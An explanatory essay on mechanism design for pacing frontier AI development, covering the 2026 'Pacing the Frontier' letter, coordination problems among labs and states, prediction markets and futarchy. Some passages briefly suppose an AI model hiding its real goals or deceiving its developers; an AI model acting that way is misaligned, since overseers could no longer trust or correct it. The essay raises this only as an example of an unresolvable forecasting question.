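# Mechanism design for collective decisions about AI development under competition

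## The decision to be made and the tools for making it

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from a desired result and works out which rules would produce it when participants have information that the rule-maker lacks and that they may prefer to hide. Economists have applied it to auctions, taxation and public works. Here, the desired result is a sound decision about whether a society should slow the development of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and how it could do so while competitors remain free to continue.

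On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Pacing here means holding development to a rate that safety work can match, instead of racing. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had 1,324 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). They included Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories argued that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research itself, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may therefore need the option of slowing development to gain time. But each company and each country faces "intense competitive pressure"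 not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone together do not exist.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted to be able to pause later, with a third party's support, rather than pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some readers took more from the letter than it contains. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, described it for CNN as urging the government to slow AI development, and Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it alongside his own call for mandatory rules (*Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The signatories proposed no rate, no trigger and no body to decide when to use the tools. One of them,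 OpenAI cofounder John Schulman, added that he would like the laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.

### Why nobody wants to go first

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gave the usual diagnosis that each laboratory does better by racing whatever the others do, yet all end up worse off than if all had held back. A laboratory that holds back alone loses customers, staff and investment. The sums at stake are large. By Axios' account, roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about AI, and a third of American wealth depends on the same shares. A firm that does slow down also has trouble proving it. The experts Nolan consulted said the laboratories want neutral, government-backed guidance that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the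 same time.

States reason in much the same way, and a state that believes it is ahead is even less willing to make a deal. After the Chinese president visited Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump explained his reluctance to cooperate with China on AI by saying, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

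David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, doesn't accept that the firms are trapped. When Amodei proposed a plan for coordinated pacing that September, Sacks answered that a company frightened by its own unreleased models should simply slow down and stop pretending to need permission. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he added that firms already face massive liability if their products enable a damaging cyberattack. Sacks has a point, because some restraint does happen without an agreement. OpenAI delayed a release that same month over its researchers' safety concerns, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company sometimes chooses not to train a model. But liability cannot make a firm answer for a rival's model. A laboratory that stops for a year removes only its own contribution to the danger, and it may lose its influence over what comes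 next.

The firms also cannot simply agree among themselves to slow development; someone with public authority has to be involved. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a pact among competitors as an agreement to restrict output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, and that existing safe harbours protect such pacts only in part.

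### Asking people what they know

The simplest way to make a collective decision about AI development would be to ask everyone affected and act on their answers. Mechanism design begins with the reasons this goes wrong.

Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, defined a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), written when Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared the Nobel prize in economics, sets out this definition. A message, or report, can be a vote, a bid or a statement of what something is worth to the sender. The outcome is the decision, often together with who pays, who receives payment and how much. Maskin pointed out in *Mechanism Design* (2007) that a government that already knew the best outcome would need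 no mechanism, since it could order that outcome by law. But the government lacks private information that citizens and laboratories have, such as what a policy is worth to a citizen or what a delay would cost a laboratory.

In a simple example, three people, Ana, Ben and Chen, must decide for their society whether to slow frontier AI development for one year. In money, the slowdown is worth +50 to Ana, –30 to Ben and –10 to Chen. A majority vote rejects it by two to one, even though its total value is +10. If the slowdown went ahead, Ana could pay Ben 31 and Chen 11 and still gain 8, which would leave all three better off than under the majority's decision.

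A planner who could see the three numbers would arrange that. But Ana, Ben and Chen each know only their own number. If the rule is to add up the reports and slow down when the sum is positive, with no payments, Ana has reason to report 1,000 and Ben to report –1,000. Paying people for the losses they claim gives them a different reason to lie. Ben claims a loss of 39, hoping to keep the difference between that and his real loss, and Chen claims 15. The reports now sum to –4, so the slowdown doesn't happen, and all three miss a deal that could have benefited them because two of them haggled.

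A better rule can sometimes solve this problem even if the planner remains uninformed. In Maskin's example, an energy authority must choose one fuel for two consumers, one of whom cares about convenience and the other about safety. Their rankings of the fuels depend on whether they care mostly about the present or the future, which both consumers know but the authority does not. The authority wants a fuel that each consumer ranks first or second.

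| | If the present matters most | If the future matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Convenience-minded consumer | gas, oil, coal, nuclear | nuclear, gas, coal, oil |
| Safety-minded consumer | nuclear, oil, coal, gas | oil, gas, coal, nuclear |
| Authority's best choice | oil | gas |

Suppose the authority asks both consumers which case holds and flips a coin when their answers conflict. The convenience-minded consumer prefers gas to oil in both cases, so always says "future". The safety-minded consumer prefers oil to gas in both, so always says "present". The authority therefore learns nothing, flips the coin every time, and is right half the time. Suppose instead that it lets the convenience-minded consumer pick a row of the next table while the safety-minded consumer picks a column.

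| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | oil | coal |
| Bottom | nuclear | gas |

When the present matters most, the safety-minded consumer prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas, so Left is the better choice whichever row the other consumer picks. The convenience-minded consumer's best response to Left is Top, because they prefer oil to nuclear, and the result is oil. When the future matters most, Bottom is better for the convenience-minded consumer in either column. The safety-minded consumer's best response is Right, and the result is gas. In both cases, the authority gets the right fuel without any payments, even though each consumer pursues their own ends.

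The premises are demanding, though, because they require both consumers to know for certain which case holds and the authority to know every ranking the consumers might have. In a decision about AI, people disagree about the facts as well as about what they want.

### Four things to ask of a mechanism

Economists call a mechanism truthful, or incentive-compatible, when no participant gains by misreporting. In the stronger version, called truthfulness in dominant strategies, honesty is each participant's best choice whatever the others do. In the weaker version, called a Bayesian equilibrium, honesty is each participant's best choice on average, given what they believe about the others and provided that the others are honest too. The weaker guarantee depends on participants having roughly correct beliefs about one another, which rival laboratories may not have.

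By the revelation principle, a designer can consider only truthful mechanisms without missing any achievable outcome. For any mechanism and the strategies people would settle into when using it, the designer can build a second mechanism that asks each person for the truth and then plays that person's strategy for them. Lying to the second mechanism would amount to playing the wrong strategy in the first, so nobody gains by it, and the outcomes are identical. So if no truthful mechanism can reach a goal, no mechanism can.

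Efficiency means choosing the option with the highest total value, which for Ana, Ben and Chen is the slowdown. The participation constraint requires that each party do at least as well by joining as by staying out. Budget balance requires that the participants' payments sum to zero, so that no money enters or leaves the group. Ana's payments of 31 and 11 meet all three conditions, but they depend on the parties reporting their values truthfully. In a majority vote between two options, voting truthfully is a dominant strategy, and no payments are needed. Majority voting is inefficient here because votes cannot show that Ana cares more than Ben and Chen combined.

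Getting all four at once is generally impossible. Hurwicz proved an early version of this in 1972. He showed that in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism that is truthful in dominant strategies and that everyone is willing to join can guarantee an efficient result. Later work showed what a designer must give up. Pivotal payments, which charge people according to how their reports affect everyone else, achieve truthfulness and efficiency, but the budget generally doesn't balance. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet balanced the budget in 1979 by settling for the weaker kind of truthfulness, but under their scheme some people would rather stay out once they know their own values.

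*Popular information*, the Academy's summary for general readers, uses the sale of a piano to show how much can be lost when participation is voluntary. Erika owns the piano, Peter might buy it, and each knows only their own valuation, which could be anywhere between 0 and 1. They name prices simultaneously, and if Peter's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. Erika overstates her valuation a little and Peter understates his, and in the best equilibrium they trade only when Peter's valuation exceeds Erika's by at least a quarter. Seven in sixteen of the worthwhile sales therefore fall through. Those sales have the least to gain, so the pair lose about 16% of the possible gains overall. Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no voluntary, unsubsidised mechanism can do better. A laboratory selling a year's delay to a government that wants one would have the same reason to exaggerate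 its costs.

George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when a shared project needs everyone's voluntary consent, the chance of funding it tends to zero as the group grows. They gave an example where this happens even though everyone knows that all could gain. As a historical parallel, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that French villages, which required unanimity to drain marshes and enclose fields, did so much later than English villages, which did not require it.

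Within one country, a government can overrule holdouts, as the English villages did. No authority can overrule the United States or China, so the participation constraint that a legislature can set aside at home applies in full between countries. This is the main reason to doubt that a mechanism that works within one society will also settle a race between several.

### Three jobs for different tools

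The September 2026 argument over pacing AI development combined three disagreements. The first was about consequences, as when Trump called the warnings "a hoax". The second was mostly about rivals, as when he said that "Whoever wins AI, wins". The third, which underlay the other two, was about who should bear the burden of waiting. Better forecasts would help with the first disagreement but do little to resolve the others.

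Pooling beliefs means combining what people know to estimate what would probably happen if development slowed, or if it did not. Markets can gather the relevant knowledge, which is scattered among engineers, security researchers, investors and officials. In theory, as a two-sided auction gains traders, prices come to reflect all their private information. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. A decision market runs a set of conditional contracts for each option and compares the prices.

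People who agree on every forecast can still want different things, so preferences have to be weighed separately. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Those figures don't show whether the 67% would give up a tenth of their pensions for a slower pace or nothing at all. Pivotal payments are meant to measure how strongly people feel by charging them for influence. Quadratic voting does this by making each further vote on an issue cost more than the last. Quadratic funding adds to private gifts to shared projects, using a formula that favours many small givers over a few large ones.

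Then somebody has to make the result binding on rivals. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the laboratory Safe Superintelligence, wrote beside his signature that pacing works only if it is done internationally, and that a bad implementation can make things worse (Financial Express, *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'*). The tools for this are conditional commitments, such as the assurance contract, a pledge that binds only if enough others make it too.

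| Job | Question | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling beliefs | What would a slowdown change? | Prediction markets, decision markets |
| Weighing preferences | How much does each outcome matter, and to whom? | Pivotal payments, quadratic voting, quadratic funding |
| Binding rivals | Why would competitors join, and keep their word? | Assurance contracts and other conditional commitments |

Futarchy, economist Robin Hanson's proposal to vote on goals and use decision markets to choose policies, covers the first two jobs but has no mechanism for the third.

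Designers tend to neglect that third job, as Hurwicz complained in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). Many economists held that a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, enforces itself. Hurwicz disagreed because the usual argument considers only the moves that the rules permit. Real players can also cheat, and they may do better by cheating even when no legal move would improve their position. Enforcement succeeds when cheating is less attractive than compliance, but a normally law-abiding player may not find it worthwhile to obey when everyone else is breaking the rules. Where enforcement is impossible or too expensive, he said, the most attractive mechanism "remains a utopia". He also observed that societies do enforce many rules, partly because some judges and officials believe in them, though those judges and officials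 work within states.

Enforcement also needs evidence, and the firms' private information is again an obstacle. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) studied a regulator who can test a provider's model but not look inside it. The provider pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence that caps its price according to the test results. The regulator wants licences under which only compliant providers expect to earn back the fee, so that the others choose not to enter. The paper proves that this can work only if no random mixture of failing systems counts as a pass. A checklist of separate requirements will often break that condition, because a provider with two models that each fail a different requirement may meet both on average by switching between the models at random. A pacing agreement that relied on a checklist of outside tests could have the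 same weakness.

Governments have so far built few tools for making this decision. In late September the United States and China set up a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Neither limits what either country may develop. In the United States, six companies agreed with the White House to hire external auditors of model safety by the end of December and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. Auditors could one day help to verify a slowdown, but these milestones don't set a pace for AI development.

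The example of Ana, Ben and Chen involves all three jobs. Suppose their values of +50, –30 and –10 assume that a foreign rival will slow down too. If the rival carries on, Ana gets less safety from the year's delay, and Ben and Chen may lose more business. If those changes lower their combined value by more than 10, the slowdown does more harm than good, and the majority was right to reject it. No vote among the three can settle what the rival will do, and the total leaves out the rival's own gains and losses.

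Ana's 50 is also partly a forecast. Suppose Ana puts the damage from a serious AI accident at 500 and thinks a year's delay would cut its probability by ten percentage points. If better-informed people would put the cut at seven points, the slowdown is worth 35 to Ana, and the total falls to –5.

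## Forecasting consequences with prediction markets

Ana's support for a slowdown depended on her guess about how much a year's delay would reduce the probability of a serious AI accident. That is a factual question, and a prediction market pays the people who know most about it to reveal what they know.

Hahn and Tetlock (2006), in *Information Markets*, give an example from the Iowa Electronic Markets, which academics at the University of Iowa started in the late 1980s for teaching. On 16 October 2004, a contract paying $1 if John Kerry won the US presidential election cost $0.39. Anyone who put Kerry's chances at 50% could expect to make 11 cents by buying one, and anyone who put them at 30% could expect to make 9 cents by selling one. The price therefore settles between the optimists' and pessimists' estimates, and moves when either group learns something new. Over four elections, the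 Iowa prices were more accurate than the polls more than 75% of the time.

A prediction market gives more weight to the opinions of people who bet more money. This helps when they bet more because they know more, but hurts when they bet more because they are richer.

### A market maker for a handful of traders

A buyer needs a seller, and on a specialised question there may be none for days. Robin Hanson's solution was an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price calculated from the trades so far. Brown and McCormick (2026), in *Carroll Mechanisms*, set out his formula, the logarithmic market scoring rule. For a question with two outcomes, it is

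C = b × ln( exp(Y/b) + exp(N/b) )

where Y and N are the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders hold, each paying $1 if it proves right, and b is a number the sponsor chooses. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. The current price of a "yes" share is exp(Y/b) divided by the sum of exp(Y/b) and exp(N/b), so the two prices always add up to 1.

If b is 100, C is 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, before anyone trades, and both prices are 0.50. A trader buys 50 "yes" shares. C rises to 97.4, so the trader pays 28.1, or about 56 cents a share, and the "yes" price ends at 0.62. The next 50 shares would cost 33.9 and take the price to 0.73.

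The sponsor can lose at most 69.3, however much people trade. Traders have paid in C minus its initial value of 69.3, and the payout is always less than C because C is larger than the number of shares outstanding on either side.

This subsidy deliberately breaks budget balance. When traders bet only against one another, anyone who suspects that the other side knows more should not trade. The sponsor's money gives informed traders something to win. A larger b offers them more and makes the price harder to move. With b at $1 million, the same move from 0.50 to 0.62 takes about $281,000, and the sponsor risks about $693,000.

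Traders expect to earn the most by moving the price to the probability they believe, because each share they buy costs more than the last. A trader who moves the price from p to r gains b × ln(r/p) if the event happens and b × ln((1 – r)/(1 – p)) if it doesn't. The second amount is negative when r is higher than p. The table shows the choices of a trader who believes the probability is 80% when the price is 0.50 and b is 100.

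| Price the trader leaves behind | Result if "yes" | Result if "no" | Average, at an 80% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | +33.6 | –51.1 | +16.7 |
| 0.80 | +47.0 | –91.6 | +19.3 |
| 0.90 | +58.8 | –160.9 | +14.8 |

A trader does best by buying until the price matches the probability they really believe. Stopping at 0.70 leaves shares on offer for less than the trader thinks they are worth, and going on to 0.90 means overpaying for the last ones.

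The argument assumes that traders care only about their average winnings and trade once. Someone who will trade again may gain by misleading other traders first and correcting the price later. Risk-averse traders stop before the price reaches their real belief, but they still move it closer. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) proved for a related market maker, in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, that even a risk-averse trader buys "yes" shares when the price is below their belief and "no" shares when it is above.

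The price can be read as a probability only if four further conditions hold, and all four are hard to meet for questions about AI. Someone must be able to determine whether the event happened, traders must have no stake in it beyond their bets, enough money must be at risk, and winners must be able to enjoy their winnings.

### Settling the bet

Before anyone can trade on "a serious AI accident by 2030", someone must specify which accidents count and who decides. Exchanges usually avoid disputes over these questions by tying a contract to a published number, but the contract is then no more reliable than that number. For example, the exchange Kalshi uses Arena, a ranking built from users' votes, to settle its weekly contracts on which AI model is best. AI experts do not regard Arena as a credible measure, according to the magazine Asterisk (2026).

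Traders can also manipulate the number that decides a contract's payout. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a contract on Polymarket, Kalshi's main competitor, that paid $1 if Bitcoin ended a five-minute window higher than it began. Someone holding the contract could buy Bitcoin in the closing seconds and push its price up enough to win. After the contract's launch in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The price then partly reversed, which would not have happened if real news had moved it.

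The researchers selected the tenth of windows with the most unusual late trading, about 1,600. When that trading went against a favourite priced at a 90% to 100% chance of winning, the favourite lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal windows. They used profits to identify 821 of roughly 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in two months, mostly from retail traders. The researchers had no direct evidence of intent, so some of the accounts may just have been lucky.

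Polymarket changed the rule in August and soon began settling the contract on the average price over the final 60 seconds. A ten-second push then moved the result only a sixth as much. The researchers used the same method to identify 921 accounts that had made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change. Those accounts made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. They would probably have done worse anyway, because they were chosen for their past profits, but late pushes also stopped changing who won.

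An AI contract that settles by a leaderboard's rankings on a single day has the same weakness, because a laboratory can time a release or tune a model to the test. Averaging results over several months and tests would make the contract harder to manipulate.

### Traders who want to move the price

Other traders want only to change the probability that officials see, which can be cheap. In the worked example, suppose the true probability is 50%. The 50 "yes" shares cost 28.1 and are worth 25 on average, so anyone can raise the displayed probability to 62% at an expected loss of 3.1, provided that nobody pushes it back. Even with b at $1 million, the expected loss is about $31,000. A laboratory that wants to look safe could afford that, as could a foreign government that wants its rivals to slow down.

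The standard answer is that other traders will correct a manipulated price because they can profit from doing so. Much of the earlier evidence supported this. When Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen racehorses and then cancelled them, the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. Hanson and Ryan Oprea argued that manipulators can even make prices more accurate, because their losses attract informed traders.

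Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on a much larger scale. They used Manifold, a platform whose users then traded in a play currency convertible into charitable donations. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they took 817 markets, many of them about AI, and randomly raised each one's price by five points, lowered it by five points or left it alone. The gap between the raised and lowered markets started at ten points and shrank to about 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

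Busier markets recovered faster. In a week, the gap closed by 33% in markets with an above-median number of traders and by 17% in the others. It closed by 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus carried the same question, which gave traders another forecast to consult, and by 23% elsewhere. Neither difference is quite statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

These markets were small, with 27 traders on average when the researchers intervened, and the researchers left out any that would have cost more than $2 to move. They later repeated the test with four-point shifts on 110 real-money markets, at an average cost of $15.72, and again the gap shrank but remained six days later. These results don't show that someone could hold a large election market five points off for two months. But most of the questions that an AI policy depends on are specialised, and a few dozen traders is a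 realistic number for them.

A bigger subsidy is only a partial defence against manipulation, because it makes the price more expensive both to distort and to correct. Cautious traders with limited budgets may then leave a distortion uncorrected. Rasooly and Rozzi's model implies that a price shift of a given size could last longer in a very high-value market for this reason. More traders and independent forecasts of the same question are better protection.

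### Where the money goes

Dai and colleagues report that combined monthly volume on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. Very little of it concerns AI. Asterisk's analysis covered all markets on the two exchanges from January 2024 to early March 2026. After removing sports, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and similar topics, its author was left with about 13,500 markets and judged 6,797 of them potentially useful to someone. The author set up Google's current internal prediction market and now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, and so has a commercial interest in the markets' shortcomings.

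| Purpose | Markets | Total volume | Main topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Geopolitical conflict above all |
| Forecasting policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | A few prominent US questions, such as a government shutdown |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | 85% on US interest rates |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | Two-thirds on the Epstein files |
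| Tracking AI | Some dozens | $25 million | Which laboratory will have the top model on a given date |

AI accounts for less than half a percent of the money in the table. The author couldn't imagine that a policymaker choosing an AI regulation would learn much from these markets.

Higher trading volume might not make prediction markets more accurate. One analysis compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes. Higher volume went with higher accuracy in markets lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but there was no significant relationship in shorter markets. The analysis suggests that the busiest topics may attract people who bet for fun, or that a few large bettors may account for most of the volume. Even in the longer markets, volume may not be the cause of the higher accuracy, because questions that attract bets also attract reporters and analysts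 whose work anyone can use.

Very thin markets seem unreliable. Kalshi's weekly contracts on COVID-19 averaged $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one implied a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000, and they did. One such miss proves little, because 3% events sometimes happen, but the author counted several big misses.

A government that wants useful market prices on AI questions will probably have to pay for them, but the sums are modest. A sponsor who ran 20 two-outcome questions, each starting at 0.50 with the liquidity parameter b at $100,000, would lose at most about $1.4 million.

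### Waiting for the payout

Many important questions about AI will take years to settle, and traders' money is tied up until then. Suppose a question settles in five years, the exchange pays no interest, and a savings account pays 4%. A dollar in savings grows to $1.22, so a bet is worth making only if it returns more than that on average. If everyone puts the probability at 50%, a share that pays $1 if its side wins is worth buying only below $0.41. The "yes" price can therefore sit anywhere from $0.41 to $0.59 without giving anyone a reason to correct it. For an event that everyone thinks has a 2% chance, the range runs from below $0.02 to about $0.19. A market could therefore show a 15% chance of an AI disaster within five years even if every trader thinks the chance is 2%.

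Exchanges can narrow the range by paying interest on stakes. Without interest, traders have good reason to prefer questions that settle soon. Even among the markets that Asterisk's author considered useful, most of the volume was on questions settling within 90 days.

Paying traders interest does not make a market on human extinction informative. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2040 is worthless to its holder, because nobody will be alive to collect. A trader who thinks the chance of extinction is 50% will pay no more for the contract than one who thinks it is 1%, so observers cannot infer the probability from the price.

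Smaller disasters distort prices less, and not always downwards. Let v be the value of a dollar after the disaster relative to its value if the disaster never happens. A trader who believes the probability is π will pay up to πv/(πv + 1 – π) for a "yes" share. If π is 10%, the trader will pay up to 0.10 when v is 1. If the disaster leaves banks and shops barely working, so that a dollar is worth a fifth as much, this falls to 0.02. But if the disaster leaves people poor and in need of cash, so that v is 2, the contract works like insurance and the trader will pay up to 0.18.

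A loan can partly replace the bet. The pessimist receives $100 now and promises to repay $200 in ten years if the world is still there. If ordinary loans cost 5% a year, this is attractive only to someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above about 19%. But the lender has to trust the borrower for a decade, and people may accept such terms more because they are short of cash than because they fear AI.

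Traders can also bet on warning signs that would come before a catastrophe, such as a cyberattack in which an AI system causes more than a stated amount of damage. Someone must then judge how much each warning sign raises the chance of the catastrophe, and the market does not test that judgement.

### Insiders at AI companies

Employees of AI laboratories are the people best placed to forecast AI development, but their employers may forbid them to trade on what they know. OpenAI updated its policy to ban betting on confidential information and then fired an employee for breaking the policy, according to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026). Semafor contacted more than 100 companies and found that few had explicit rules on such betting.

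The alleged insider trading that led to the firing may not have been an isolated case. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the analytics firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts around events at OpenAI. Thirteen newly created accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser.

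Prosecutors have also charged a Google software engineer with using confidential business information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). According to Fortune (2026), the complaint alleges that the engineer bet on the musician d4vd to be the year's most-searched person when the market price implied a near-zero chance. If the allegation is true, the public price was badly wrong and an insider stood to profit by correcting it, which is how prediction markets are meant to work.

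Insiders win money from other traders, so outsiders who expect to lose will leave, and the market will become thinner. A sponsored market maker reduces this problem because its subsidy covers part of the insiders' winnings. But the information still belongs to the employer, and an insider may be able to cause the event as well as foresee it, for example by delaying a release.

Bets on harmful events make this worry more serious. In 2003 a public outcry ended a Pentagon agency's plan for a market on political risks in the Middle East. The press described it as betting on where and when terrorists would strike, although Rasooly and Rozzi note that it would not have allowed such bets. Hahn and Tetlock, who were more sympathetic to the plan than most, conceded that terrorists could have profited from a market on attacks. Terrorists could also have searched its prices for clues to the government's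 security plans.

That last problem matters for AI because rivals can read prices too. If a public market drew out what laboratory staff know about unreleased models, foreign competitors would learn it at the same time. A market open only to selected staff and officials would leak less, but it would have few traders and so would need the market maker's subsidy. Google, Microsoft and the CIA have experimented with internal markets.

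### AI systems as forecasters

Skilled forecasters used to be scarce, which made thin markets hard to fix. AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people, at least on questions that settle within months. Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the two teams scored equally.

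| Contest | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | –11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | –8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | –17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | –20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | –1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | –0.26 |

The summer gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. In September, an AI for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

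ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions), produced a similar result. In July 2026 several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the finding in *Not So Fast*, saying that AI systems have not equalled its forecasters in a small sample of client work. It also cites the large leads that professionals used to hold on Metaculus, but the 2026 results have made that argument out of date.

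AI forecasters are already making money as traders. Hindustan Times reported that one developer turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. AI traders could make it much cheaper to get a sensible price on an obscure AI question. An official could also skip the market and consult several AI forecasters directly.

Neither option solves the earlier problems. Success on questions that settle within months is weak evidence of accuracy ten years ahead. Adding more bots doesn't necessarily help, since a team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored –12.08. If the forecasting systems run on models from OpenAI or Google, those companies have a stake in what the systems predict about AI regulation.

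Good Judgment also warns that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecasts whenever the market moves. Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations show how this could help a manipulator. Prices recovered about 40% of the way from a five-point push when each trader held to an independent belief, but did not recover when every trader adopted the market price as their own belief.

### Questions that nobody can settle

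Some questions never get an answer. If a society slows AI development for a year and no accident follows, nobody will observe what would have happened without the slowdown. People may also never find out whether a retired model had been hiding its real goals.

Hahn and Tetlock describe a proposal by the legal scholar Michael Abramowicz to have traders predict the result of a cost-benefit analysis that a designated expert will carry out later. A government could promise that a panel will judge in 2031 how much the slowdown reduced the risk, and open a market now on the panel's answer. The price would forecast the panel's opinion. That forecast is useful if the panel is competent and independent, and if rival governments would accept its members.

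Settling the market on its own final price gives traders no reason to think about the question, because they would buy whatever they expected others to buy. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, calls such a market a bubble without fundamental value. It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled on final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the traders had thought that real results would decide their bets, so its accuracy is not evidence that settling on final prices works.

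Srinivasan, Karger and Chen designed a more careful version in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023). Forecasters report probabilities one after another, and after each report the market closes with a fixed probability. The rule then scores all but a few forecasters by how close their reports came to the final one. The last forecaster has seen the earlier reports and so knows more than the others did. If a forecaster reports p and the final forecast is r, the score is r × ln(p) + (1 – r) × ln(1 – p).

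Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 60% and expects the final forecast to be either 90% or 30%, with equal chances. The average of those is 60%, so reporting 60% gives the forecaster the highest expected score. The incentive is the same as if the event itself settled the bet.

This works because forecasters expect later evidence to raise their estimate as much as lower it, so their best guess of a better-informed colleague's forecast is their own forecast. That holds only if everyone would draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, an assumption economists call a common prior. Brown and McCormick conclude that self-resolving markets are not truthful without a common prior.

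People who disagree about AI risk often lack a common prior. A safety researcher may put the chance that a model is deceiving its developers at 30%, but expect the final forecast to come from a sceptic who will say 3% whatever the earlier reports show. If the market scores reports against the final forecast, the researcher earns most by reporting 3%, and the market records agreement even though the two still disagree. The alternative for forecasting the effects of a slowdown is a decision market, which settles bets on the option the government chooses according to what then happens.

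## Letting forecasts choose the policy: decision markets and futarchy

In a decision market, traders forecast the results of each option before anyone acts, and the prices determine the choice. *Futarchy* (Hanson, 2000) proposes running a whole government this way, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define and manage a measure of national welfare, while speculators would bet on which policies would raise it.

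The case for futarchy starts from the gap between rich and poor countries. Hanson argued that natural resources and human abilities explain little of it, and that poor nations, many of them democracies, more often adopted bad policies. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that democracy both combines people's values and pools their information, but does the second job badly. Futarchy therefore keeps elections for setting goals and replaces only the way information is pooled. *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013) adds that economists who recommend a policy because regressions suggest it will raise GDP should be willing to accept similar advice from a market.

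The policy that futarchy chooses depends heavily on the welfare measure. A measure based on GDP over five years would favour a policy that raised output for those five years, even if it caused a catastrophe in the sixth. In futarchy, Ana, Ben and Chen would argue about how much weight the measure should give to accidents, jobs and military strength, and would leave traders to forecast the effects of a slowdown.

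### One market for each option

Suppose legislators adopt a welfare index from 0 to 100, which statisticians will publish in 2032. A contract pays one cent for each point. An exchange opens two markets in this contract, one for the case where the government slows frontier AI development for a year and one for the case where development continues. On a date announced in advance, the government compares the prices. If the slowdown contract costs $0.72 and the other costs $0.70, the government slows development.

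The exchange then refunds every trade in the "continue" market and keeps the slowdown trades open until 2032. Someone who bought 1,000 slowdown contracts for $720 receives $750 if the index reaches 75, and $650 if it reaches only 65.

Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* show how to get the same information without refunds, from the prices of ordinary contracts. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the United States moves its troops costs $0.20, and one that pays $1 if it moves them and war follows costs $0.06. Traders then put the chance of war if the troops move at 0.06/0.20, or 30%. A similar pair of contracts gives the chance of war if the troops stay.

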